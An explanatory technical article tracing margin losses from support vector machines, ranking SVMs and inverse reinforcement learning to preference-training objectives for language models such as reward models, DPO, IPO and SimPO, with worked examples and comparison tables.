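# Margin losses from support vector machines to metric learning, and what they predict about reward learning for language models

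## What is a margin loss, and how does a preference become a classification problem?

A margin loss is a training objective that penalises a model for wrong answers and for right answers that outscore the alternatives by too little. The idea dates from the 1960s, when it was used for classification, the task of sorting inputs into categories. Its best-known product is the support vector machine, whose soft-margin form was introduced in 1995. Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, and metric learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together, use losses of the same kind. Most objectives that train language models on human preferences do too. A person marks the better of two responses, and training pushes the model's score for that response above its score for the other.

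The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. Each input is a list of numbers x (word counts in an email, say) with a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for everything else. The classifier has one weight for each number, collected in a list w, and an offset b. Its score is w·x + b: multiply each number by its weight, add the products, add the offset. A positive score means "spam". The margin of an example is the label times the score,

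u = y(w·x + b),

so it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. It is also a lead. Give the class +1 half of the score and the class −1 minus half of it, and u is the distance by which the right class beats the wrong one.

The margin depends on the scale of the weights, so a large margin doesn't necessarily mean a confident classification. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and a spam email has x = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, and the margin is also 8. Doubling the weights and the offset raises the margin to 16, but every email keeps its class because doubling a score doesn't change its sign. The lecture notes for Stanford's machine-learning course therefore distinguish this functional margin from the geometric margin, which is u divided by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖. The geometric margin is the distance from the example to the decision boundary, the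 line (or, in more dimensions, the plane) where the score is zero. In the example, ‖w‖ is 5 before the doubling and 10 after it, so the geometric margin is 1.6 both times.

### The soft-margin support vector machine

Many boundaries may separate the same training data without error. The support vector machine picks the one with the largest geometric margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Rescaling the weights and bias together doesn't move the boundary, so we can choose the scale that gives the nearest example a functional margin of exactly 1. Its distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, so smaller weights give a larger geometric margin. Finding the best boundary becomes a standard optimisation problem, which is to minimise ½‖w‖² while keeping every example's functional margin at least 1.

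This works only if some boundary does separate the data, and a single outlier can swing the result a long way. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, dealt with data that no boundary separates. Their first thought was to make as few training errors as possible and to separate the rest with the widest gap. But minimising the number of errors is in general NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for it. They replaced the count of errors with the sum of the amounts by which examples fall short. In the version now standard, the objective is

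minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − uᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples and C is a constant that the designer picks. The expression max(0, 1 − u) is the hinge loss. It is zero once an example meets the target margin of 1, and below that it grows by one unit for each unit of shortfall.

Without the penalty on the weights, the target margin would have almost no effect. On separable data, one could take any boundary that makes no errors, however badly placed, and multiply the weights until every margin passed 1. The penalty raises the loss as the weights grow, so a large u has to come from the examples' distance to the boundary, which scaling cannot change. The same problem arises in much larger models. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, observe that a language model's scores have no upper bound, so training can meet any fixed target margin on pairs the model already ranks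 correctly by scaling up the scores.

The weights of the trained machine are a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and the optimality conditions determine most of the coefficients αᵢ. An example with a margin above 1 gets α = 0, one with a margin below 1 gets α = C, and one with a margin of exactly 1 can get any value from 0 to C. The examples with nonzero coefficients are called support vectors, and retraining on them alone gives the same boundary. Cortes and Vapnik report a practical problem in which support vectors made up as little as 3% of the training data.

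No example's coefficient can exceed C. A mislabelled example far on the wrong side of the boundary is always a support vector with coefficient C, however large its error.

### Five losses and how hard they push

A designer ultimately wants to reduce the number of mistakes. For each example, this count is a step function of the margin u, equal to 1 when u is negative and 0 when it is positive. Gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all current models, changes the weights a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a step function is flat on both sides of the step and so gives no direction. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a function of u that replaces the count and is easier to minimise. The hinge loss is one example. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−u)), is similar to the hinge but smooth, and never quite reaches zero. The exponential loss, exp(−u), is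 used in AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm. The squared loss, (u − 1)², is smallest at a margin of exactly 1 and rises on both sides. Mohri and Zhong also consider powers of the hinge, including the cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − u)³.

An example's effect on training depends on the slope of the loss at its margin, not on the value of the loss. The table gives the negative of that slope, which measures how strongly an example pushes its own margin upward, for an easy example (u = 3), a borderline one (u = 0.2) and a badly misranked one (u = −4).

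| Loss | Formula | Push at u = 3 | Push at u = 0.2 | Push at u = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−u)) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Exponential | exp(−u) | 0.05 | 0.82 | 54.6 |
| Squared | (u − 1)² | −4 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Cubic hinge | max(0, 1 − u)³ | 0 | 1.92 | 75 |

The absolute sizes mean little, since a designer can rescale any loss by changing the step size. The useful comparison is along each row.

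Under the hinge loss, easy examples have no effect, and all the others push equally hard, however far they fall short of the target margin. This cap on each example's push is the ceiling C again, expressed through the loss. Under the logistic loss, an example's push also never exceeds 1, and the example at −4 pushes only about twice as hard as the borderline one. But the push shrinks as examples get easier without ever reaching zero. About twenty examples at u = 3 together push as hard as one at u = −4, so in a data set where most examples are easy, their combined push is substantial.

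With the exponential loss, one badly misranked example weighs as much as 67 borderline ones. This heavy weight helps training correct a real mistake, but it also makes the model fit the error if the label is wrong. The cubic hinge behaves similarly at these margins, with a ratio of 39, but gives easy examples no weight. The squared loss has a moderate ratio of about 6 and a negative entry in the first column, because it pushes an example that is right by 3 back down toward the target of 1. This is a defect in plain classification, but it looks better where runaway scores are a danger.

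Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for strong pushes in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*. They study models that must score positive examples above negative ones, and they compare four of these losses and the squared hinge, max(0, 1 − u)², by the same measure. The squared hinge pushes with strength 0, 1.6 and 10 at the three margins of the table. It is the only one of the five whose push both stops at the target margin and grows in proportion to the error. When every pair in a batch violates the target, the hinge can only move the average score of the positives away from the average score of the negatives, whereas the squared hinge also responds to which pairs are worst. Their experiments on image and text tasks support their preference for the squared hinge. But the argument assumes that the worst pairs are real errors, and Mohri and Zhong, who favour the cubic hinge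 on other grounds, acknowledge that people often choose losses with a bounded penalty because they are robust to wrong labels.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a 2006 result by Bartlett and colleagues on when a low surrogate loss implies few mistakes. A convex loss of this kind controls the error rate exactly when it has a slope at u = 0 and the slope is negative. All five losses in the table meet this condition. Mohri and Zhong object that the classical result lets the model be any function, while a real network belongs to a restricted family. Suppose every model in the family gives two near-synonymous responses scores that are equal or differ only a tiny amount. A model that gives both the same score then has almost the lowest achievable loss on that pair, but it can still count as ranking the pair wrongly. Their proof puts the whole data distribution on one such pair,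 so it shows that no universal guarantee exists, but not how often the problem occurs in ordinary training.

### From two classes to two items

A preference marks one response as better than another without labelling either one "good". With a linear score, this becomes a classification problem. If the vectors p and q describe the chosen and rejected responses, the model ranks them correctly when w·p > w·q, or equivalently when w·(p − q) > 0. The model is therefore a linear classifier whose input is the difference p − q and whose label is +1. For example, with w = (3, 1), p = (2, 1) and q = (1, 3), the scores are 7 and 6. The difference vector is (1, −2), and its score is 3 − 2 = 1, which is the chosen response's lead. Presenting the pair in the opposite order flips the sign of both the difference and the label, so the margin stays the same. The offset b cancels, as does anything else the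 two responses share.

Nothing in this depends on linearity. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, carry out the same derivation for a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number r. The thing to classify is the pair, the prediction is the difference of the two rewards, and the margin is

u = r(chosen) − r(rejected).

Any loss in the table can then train the reward model. At u = −4, the model scores the rejected response four points higher than the chosen one.

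As Tang and colleagues point out, a more general classifier could take both responses as input together and directly predict which one is preferred. Using a difference of two scores instead assumes that all responses fall into one order from worst to best. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, and at least one of the three margins will be zero or negative however long training runs.

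The usual way to choose among the losses goes through a model of the people doing the comparing. Bradley and Terry proposed it in 1952. Every item i has a hidden strength θᵢ, and the probability that i wins a comparison with j is

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in strength. Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Predictions depend only on these differences, so adding 10 to every strength doesn't change them. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) rules out such shifts by requiring the strengths to sum to zero.

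Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, by minimising −log P for each pair. Since −log P equals log(1 + exp(−u)), minimising the logistic loss in the table fits the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. The push on a pair equals the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. At u = 3 that probability is 5%, so the push is 0.05. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works out the corresponding update for a language model trained directly on preferences. Each step moves the model's parameters along the difference between the two responses' features, scaled by a weight for the pair. This weight is one half at the start, when all margins are zero, and shrinks as the margin grows.

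An ordinary classifier, such as a spam filter, needs only the sign of its score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the reward model's task as binary classification whose ultimate goal is a continuous score for later optimisation, so the sizes of the margins matter too. The choice of loss therefore has consequences that ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, does not reveal. Tang and colleagues note that if people choose as Bradley and Terry supposed, the logistic loss recovers the true strengths up to a constant. The squared loss instead recovers a score that follows the probability of beating a randomly drawn response. If the model can rank every training pair correctly, the logistic loss keeps falling however large the margins grow, while the hinge loss stops falling once they reach its target. This situation is not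 unusual, because the loss treats a pair that one person has judged once in the same way as a preference held with certainty.

### How preferences train a language model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described an early and influential recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI. People first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them; then people ranked the model's outputs. In the general scheme, as set out in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the imitation-trained model generates pairs of answers, and annotators mark the better one in each. A reward model, which starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, learns from these pairs by the logistic loss. The language model, now called the policy, then generates new responses, and reinforcement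 learning adjusts it to make the average reward high, minus a penalty equal to a constant β times a measure of how far its probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen copy, the reference policy. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and apply a margin loss to the policy's own probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places preference training between two other stages of current practice, imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, and notes that it often has to use noisier data than imitation does.

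If fitting a reward model is classification of differences, then what researchers learned about margins on spam, digits and faces should help predict how reward models behave. The oldest claim, about generalization, is that a classifier with wide geometric margins on its training data will make fewer errors on new data. That claim came from models with a penalty on the size of their weights, and whether it holds for large networks trained on pairs is open to test. The second topic is wrong labels. In preference data, a wrong label is a pair with its two responses swapped, and the last column of the table suggests that the choice of loss should determine how much damage such pairs do. The same column is relevant to the third topic, hard examples. A pair at u = −4 may be the most instructive one in the data set or an annotator's mistake, and the push is the same in both cases.

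## How were margins used to learn rankings and rewards before language models?

The idea of learning a preference by classifying the difference between two items dates from the late 1990s, when it was used to rank documents. A person sorts some of the documents found for a query into ordered grades ("relevant", "partially relevant", "irrelevant"), and a model has to order the rest. Statisticians had handled such data with a probability model of a hidden variable behind the grades. In *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression*, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999) wanted a method that assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. In a companion paper, *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, they count inversions, the pairs that a model puts in the wrong order. They prove that this count equals, up to a constant factor, the number of mistakes a classifier makes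 on the pairs.

Their classifier is a support vector machine. For every pair in which p has a better grade than q, it has the constraint

w·(p − q) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0,

and training minimises ‖w‖² + C · Σ ξ. At the optimum the slack variable ξ equals the pair's hinge loss, so this is the soft-margin machine with differences as its inputs. Herbrich and colleagues tried it on one medical query with 107 documents. After training on between 6 and 24 graded documents, it ordered the others better than a support vector machine that treated the grades as unrelated classes. On artificial data, though, it was nearly level with plain regression on the grade numbers.

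### Clicks as preferences

Relevance grades are expensive because someone has to read the documents. In 2002, Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* used search logs instead, which cost almost nothing. It treats a click as a sign that the user prefers the clicked link to every link above it that they skipped. If someone clicks on links 1, 3 and 7, they prefer link 3 to link 2, and link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. A click doesn't show that a page is relevant in any absolute sense, because people click on the best of what they see. Joachims cites logs for three ranking methods of clearly different quality, in which the average position of the clicked links was almost the same, between 6.0 and 6.3.

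His ranking support vector machine has one constraint for each such pair,

w·Φ(query, better page) ≥ w·Φ(query, worse page) + 1 − ξ,

where Φ lists features such as a page's position in Google's results and the overlap between its title and the query. Constraints only ever compare pages for the same query. A score of 5 on one query and a score of 5 on another need not mean the same thing, and this is equally true of a reward model trained on pairs of responses to one prompt.

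Every pair the clicking rule produces contradicts the order on the screen, so a model could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. Joachims added 50 constraints for each clicked page, requiring it to rank above pages drawn at random from the candidates, partly to keep the learned ranking close to the original ones.

Joachims first trained on 112 of his own searches from October 2001. The error on held-out pairs fell to about 10%, well below that of Google or MSNSearch. To test whether the method also gave users better results, he then trained on 260 queries from about 20 researchers and students in Dortmund and merged the learned ranking with a rival's into a single list. Users could not tell which ranking had supplied a link. They clicked on more of the learned ranking's top links in 29 queries and on more of Google's in 13, with the other 46 tied or without clicks. The model's inputs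 included the positions that five search engines gave each page, so it might have won just by pooling them. He therefore tested it against a ranking that pooled the five engines without learning, and the learned ranking won by 21 queries to 9. The users were a small group with similar interests, and the model had learned to favour a computer-science library, so the result is better evidence that a ranking can be tailored to a group than that it can beat Google in general.

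### Worse answers must lose by more

Some tasks have answers made of many parts. There are about 209 billion ways to read a handwritten word of eight letters, and all but one are wrong, though not equally wrong. With a fixed target margin, the correct reading must beat a reading with one bad letter by as much as it beats gibberish. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, in *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (2003), made the target grow with the number of mistakes:

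score(correct reading) − score(y) ≥ (number of wrong letters in y) − ξ, for every reading y.

They tested this on about 6,100 words from 150 writers. With the same simple features, their error per letter was 16% lower than that of a conditional random field, a probability model of the whole word trained by maximum likelihood. With richer features, too numerous for the probability model to use, their error was 45% lower than the conditional random field's. On a second task, labelling linked web pages, their error was 40% lower than that of a likelihood-trained model with identical features. These results favour margins over probabilities, but they don't isolate the effect of scaling the margin, because neither experiment included a model of the whole word or website with a fixed target margin.

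*Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables* (Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues, 2005) extended the idea to any measure of error Δ and added an alternative. If u is the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's score, Taskar's version penalises the shortfall Δ − u. The alternative keeps the target margin at 1 and multiplies the shortfall by Δ, giving Δ · (1 − u). In both versions, negative values count as zero, and the wrong answer with the largest penalty determines the slack.

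Scaling the margin and scaling the slack can focus training on different wrong answers. Suppose one wrong answer has Δ = 10 and already scores 6 below the correct answer, while a near miss has Δ = 1 and scores 0.5 below it. Scaling the margin gives penalties of 4 and 0.5, so training concentrates on the first answer, even though it is already about 400 times less likely than the correct one if the scores are log odds. Scaling the slack gives penalties of 0 and 0.5, so training concentrates on the near miss. Tsochantaridis and colleagues criticize scaled margins for focusing training on answers that already score well below the correct one. They also point out that with scaled margins, doubling every Δ changes the solution unless the designer also rescales the features, whereas with scaled slack, adjusting C is enough.

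### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, but people often cannot write one down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving. They could drive competently but doubted they could specify how to weigh a safe distance against speed, lane changes and other factors. They proposed inferring the weights from an expert's behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning.

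They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w. Each policy has a list μ of feature totals, found by adding up each feature over a drive, with later moments discounted, and averaging over many drives. The policy's value is w·μ. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weight vector w, of length at most 1, that maximizes the margin t by which the expert's value exceeds that of every policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. Finding the weights is a support vector machine problem with the expert as the only positive example and the learner's policies as the negatives.

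The algorithm succeeds when the margin t falls below a small ε, so that no reward in the family separates the expert from the learner's policies by more than ε. A suitable random mixture of those policies then performs within ε of the expert on the true reward, whatever it is. Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm may never recover that reward, but it doesn't need to for imitation in the same environment.

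A robot that must plan routes on new maps does need a reward that carries over. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned one from routes that an expert had drawn on maps, and they borrowed the scaled margin from structured prediction. If f(y) counts the features along a path y, the constraint is

w·f(demonstration) + ξ ≥ w·f(y) + L(y), for every path y,

where L(y) can be the number of map cells that y visits and the demonstration does not. A path that barely departs from the demonstration may score almost as well, but a completely different one must score much worse. The constraint also excludes a degenerate answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every path optimal, including the expert's, but it gives the expert no lead.

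In a simple example, a map has road and grass cells, and a demonstrated path that stays on the road is compared with two alternative paths. The first guess at the reward is −1 per road cell and −2 per grass cell.

| Path | Road cells | Grass cells | L | Total reward | Demonstration's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | – |
| Detour | 5 | 1 | 1 | −7 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 2 | 3 | 3 | −8 | 2 |

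This reward would satisfy a fixed target margin of 1, because the demonstration scores 2 higher than the shortcut. It falls short of the scaled margin of 3, which leaves a slack of 1.

Real maps have too many paths to list, so the algorithm uses planning to find the path that most violates its constraint. It adds a bonus of 1 to every cell off the demonstration and runs an ordinary route planner to find the best path. Here the totals become −6, −6 and −5, and the planner returns the shortcut. The algorithm then moves the weights along the demonstration's features minus the shortcut's, (6, 0) − (2, 3) = (4, −3). With a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the penalty on the weights, the rewards become −0.6 for road and −2.3 for grass. The demonstration now leads the other two paths by 1.7 and 4.5, so both constraints hold.

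Ratliff and colleagues found that the learned rewards carried over to unseen regions. On the same satellite image, a demonstration along the road taught the planner to follow roads, and one through the woods taught it to stay under the trees. They also trained a classifier to predict the expert's next step directly. It was right 70–85% of the time, but its routes were poor. Their theory also supports scaling the margin, because if every wrong path counted as equally bad, their bound on the learner's total error would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map.

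### Margins or probabilities?

Two years later, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) argued for dropping the margin. Bagnell is an author of both this paper and *Maximum Margin Planning*. The 2008 paper starts from the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Maximum margin planning picks a reward under which the demonstration scores clearly higher than the alternatives, but if the expert is inconsistent or the features miss something the expert cares about, there may be no such reward. Matching the expert's feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng do, leaves the choice of policy ambiguous, because many mixtures of policies have the same totals.

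Ziebart and colleagues choose, among all the distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preferences of its own. When actions have predictable results, it has the form

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all paths. Under the first guess in the table, the demonstration gets a probability of 67%, the detour 24% and the shortcut 9%. Training raises the probability of what the expert did. A bad route is now an unlikely event, where before it was a violated constraint. If there are only two paths, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

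Margin methods included slack variables from the start, so inconsistent demonstrations raise the loss without making the problem unsolvable. How well this handles inconsistency depends on how the loss penalizes slack. Suppose a driver takes the road nine times and the shortcut once, and ignore the detour and the penalty on the weights. Each road trip requires the road to lead by 3. The shortcut trip requires the shortcut to lead by 4, the number of road cells it avoids. If the loss is proportional to the slack, the best compromise is for the road to lead by exactly 3. The result is the same if the driver splits the trips six to four, so the learned reward doesn't reflect how consistent the driver was. The maximum-entropy model gives the road a lead of 2.2 for the nine-to-one split and 0.4 for the six-to-four split. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their own experiments,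 gives similar leads of 2.3 and 0.2. Whether the reward reflects the driver's consistency therefore depends more on the shape of the loss than on whether the loss was derived from a margin or a probability.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the methods on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Each method predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips from their start and end points. The maximum-entropy model's preferred route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 75% for maximum margin planning and 72% for the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the driver's route in 53% of trips, compared with 47% for the margin method. These gains are moderate, but the maximum-entropy model can also estimate how likely a driver is to turn onto a given street, which the margin method cannot do.

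Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning has to compute the sum Z over every path, whereas the margin method needs only the best one. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues trained on a smaller set of reasonably good routes. Margin planning also stayed in use on robots. In *Learning to search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009) report hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving over rough terrain with later methods of this family, and they treat imperfect demonstrations as one of the practical problems.

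### What returned with language models

With preference pairs, the probability model's normalizing sum has only two terms, so the model takes no more computation than the margin. That removes one reason to prefer the hinge loss. The usual reward model is in effect Joachims's ranking machine with a neural network in place of w·Φ and the logistic loss in place of the hinge. But Mohri and Zhong identify the hinge in SLiC-HF, a 2023 method that trains the policy directly on preferences, while DPO uses the logistic loss. Methods mostly no longer search for the output that most violates the margin, because each preference pair already includes a rejected response.

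Error-scaled margins have also returned in a variant of DPO by Mohri and Zhong, who credit structured support vector machines as the inspiration. Its target margin grows with the difference in meaning between the two responses. This only partly matches the older work, where the number of wrong letters measured how bad a reading was. A difference in meaning does not measure how much worse one response is than another. Two good poems on one theme may have little in common, and a right and a wrong answer to a sum may differ by a single digit.

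## Which training objectives for language models are margin losses?

Most preference objectives for language models apply a classification loss to the difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses. They differ in the score they use, the shape of the loss and the target margin. Tang and colleagues derive a preference objective from any convex loss that is decreasing at a margin of zero by writing the difference in reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives something close to SLiC-HF. In 2024, Tang and colleagues knew of no preference method that used the exponential loss or the squared hinge.

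### Reward models

The usual Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model, log(1 + exp(−u)) with u = r(chosen) − r(rejected), has no target margin. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 also recorded how much they preferred the winner, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The training report, *Llama 2* (2023), describes a loss that uses this rating to set a target m for each pair:

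log(1 + exp(−(u − m))), with a larger m for a stronger preference.

The ratings contain information, because the helpfulness reward model correctly ordered 81% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set but only 55% of the pairs with the weakest rating.

Subtracting m moves the logistic curve to the right, but training on a pair continues after its lead reaches m, unlike with a hinge. The gradient with respect to the lead has size one half at that point and shrinks gradually as the lead grows. When the lead is far above m, the gradient is about exp(m) times what it would be without the margin. When the model ranks the pair badly wrong, the margin hardly changes the gradient, which is already close to its maximum size of 1. The margin therefore acts much like extra weight on strongly preferred pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Lambert gives the example of a response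 rated 5 against one rated 2, with m = 3, which multiplies the gradient by about 20 when the lead is far above m.

Lambert also reports that margin terms never became standard. Most teams reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", and Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished with scale.

### Scores from the policy itself

The other objectives score a response by how probable the policy makes it. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, did this with a hinge, for a model that summarises Reddit posts:

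max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ log π(target text).

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to a whole response, given the prompt. The margin δ is set to 1, so the chosen summary must be at least 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The last term keeps a good summary probable, which holds the policy near its starting point without a second copy of the model in memory. Tang and colleagues drop that term and measure probabilities relative to a reference policy, so the "SLiC" they analyze is similar but not identical to the published method.

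DPO does use a reference policy, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the reinforcement-learning objective, in which the penalty for drifting from the reference is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, the policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response's reference probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

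r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives DPO:

log(1 + exp(−u)), with u = β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))].

This is the reward-model loss with implicit rewards as the scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality. Under mild assumptions, every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model can be written as an implicit reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

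IPO (identity preference optimization), by Azar and colleagues, keeps DPO's log-ratios but changes the shape. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out the general objective behind it, which maximises the average of some function Ψ of the probability that a response wins a comparison, minus the usual KL penalty. If Ψ is the log odds and people choose as Bradley and Terry supposed, this is ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning. But log odds make a rise from 98% to 99% worth as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. IPO uses the probability itself and arrives at

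(ρ − 1/(2β))²,

where ρ is the bracket in DPO's formula. It needs no Bradley-Terry assumption, and it pulls ρ back down if it exceeds 1/(2β). Papers scale this loss differently. Tang and colleagues write it as (βρ − 1)², and their β is twice the one used here.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the score instead. A deployed policy generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference involved, whereas DPO trains a ratio to the reference. After DPO training, they found, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore uses that average directly:

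log(1 + exp(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − γ))), with s(y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x).

|y| is the number of tokens in the response. Without this division, long responses would start at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability, and training would have to inflate them to compensate. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a target margin γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, replaced SimPO's logistic with a hinge. If M is the chosen response's lead in average log-probability, their loss is

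max(0, γ − M), with γ between 0 and 1.

SimPO approaches the hinge loss as its β grows, because the logistic curve that weights each pair's gradient gets steeper around the target margin. In the limit, pairs below the target get full weight and pairs past it get none. In one training run, the share of pairs past the target, and so with no gradient, rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. These pairs correspond to the training examples of a support vector machine that are not support vectors.

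Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, gave DPO a target for each pair. With u as in DPO, the loss of their method, ODPO, is

log(1 + exp(−(u − Δ))), with Δ = α · f(rating of chosen − rating of rejected).

The function f is increasing, and the ratings can come from people or from an automatic scorer such as a toxicity classifier. This loss is Llama 2's loss applied to implicit rewards, and a smooth version of the error-scaled margin that Taskar and colleagues used for handwriting. Amini and colleagues interpret the label as saying that the chosen response is better by at least Δ. If a certain kind of random noise is added to both rewards, 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the probability that the chosen response has the higher reward, and 1/(1 + exp(−(u − Δ))) is the probability that its reward is higher by more than Δ. For example, if the implicit rewards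 are equal and Δ is 1, each response has a 27% chance of exceeding the other by more than 1, and there is a 46% chance that the difference is smaller.

Several other methods in Meng and colleagues' comparison fit the same pattern. RRHF is a hinge on average log-probability with a target of zero. ORPO applies the logistic loss to the log odds of each response's average token probability. R-DPO adds a target to DPO that falls as the chosen response gets longer relative to the rejected one, so pairs whose chosen response may have been preferred for its length have less influence on training. KTO doesn't fit, because it compares each response with a moving threshold and needs no pairs.

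The choice of score can determine whether a pair counts as correctly ranked. Suppose the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 30. The reference policy gives them log-probabilities of −52 and −43, and the trained policy gives them −50 and −48 partway through training. The last column shows the push on each objective's own margin, so its sign and whether it is zero matter more than its size.

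| Objective | Score | Shape | Target | Margin | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | log π | hinge | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| DPO (β = 0.1) | β log(π/π_ref) | logistic | 0 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| ODPO (β = 0.1) | β log(π/π_ref) | logistic | 1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| IPO (β = 0.1) | log(π/π_ref) | squared | 5 | 7 | −4 |
| SimPO (β = 2) | (β/\|y\|) log π | logistic | 1 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| RePO | (1/\|y\|) log π | hinge | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

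The policy ranks the pair incorrectly under SLiC-HF's score, since the rejected response is still about seven times as probable as the chosen one. The ranking is correct under DPO's score because the policy favors the chosen response more than the reference does, though the shift is more than IPO's target. The ranking is also correct under SimPO and RePO, but only because the chosen response is more probable per token.

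### What each shape recovers when people disagree

The formulas above treat each pair as having one winner. Now suppose that a fraction p of annotators prefers the first response and the rest prefer the second, and that the model can set the first response's lead u freely. A share p of the labels then has margin u, and a share 1 − p has margin −u. The average logistic loss is

p log(1 + exp(−u)) + (1 − p) log(1 + exp(u)).

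Its slope is 1/(1 + exp(−u)) − p, which is zero when the predicted probability equals p, at u = log(p/(1 − p)).

The average hinge loss is p · max(0, 1 − u) + (1 − p) · max(0, 1 + u). Between −1 and 1 its slope is 1 − 2p, which is negative when a majority prefers the first response, so the loss falls until u = 1. Past 1, only the minority's labels contribute, and the loss rises with slope 1 − p. The minimum is therefore at u = 1 for any p above one half and below 1.

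For the squared loss, setting the slope of p(u − 1)² + (1 − p)(u + 1)² to zero gives u = 2p − 1.

| Loss | Lead at the minimum | p = 0.75 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.10 | 4.60 | infinite |
| Hinge | 1 if p > ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Squared | 2p − 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 |

A hinge loss keeps the order of the two responses but discards the strength of the preference. A reward model that reached this minimum would give the same score lead to a response that three in four people prefer and to one that nearly everyone prefers. The result in the previous section's road and shortcut example had the same cause.

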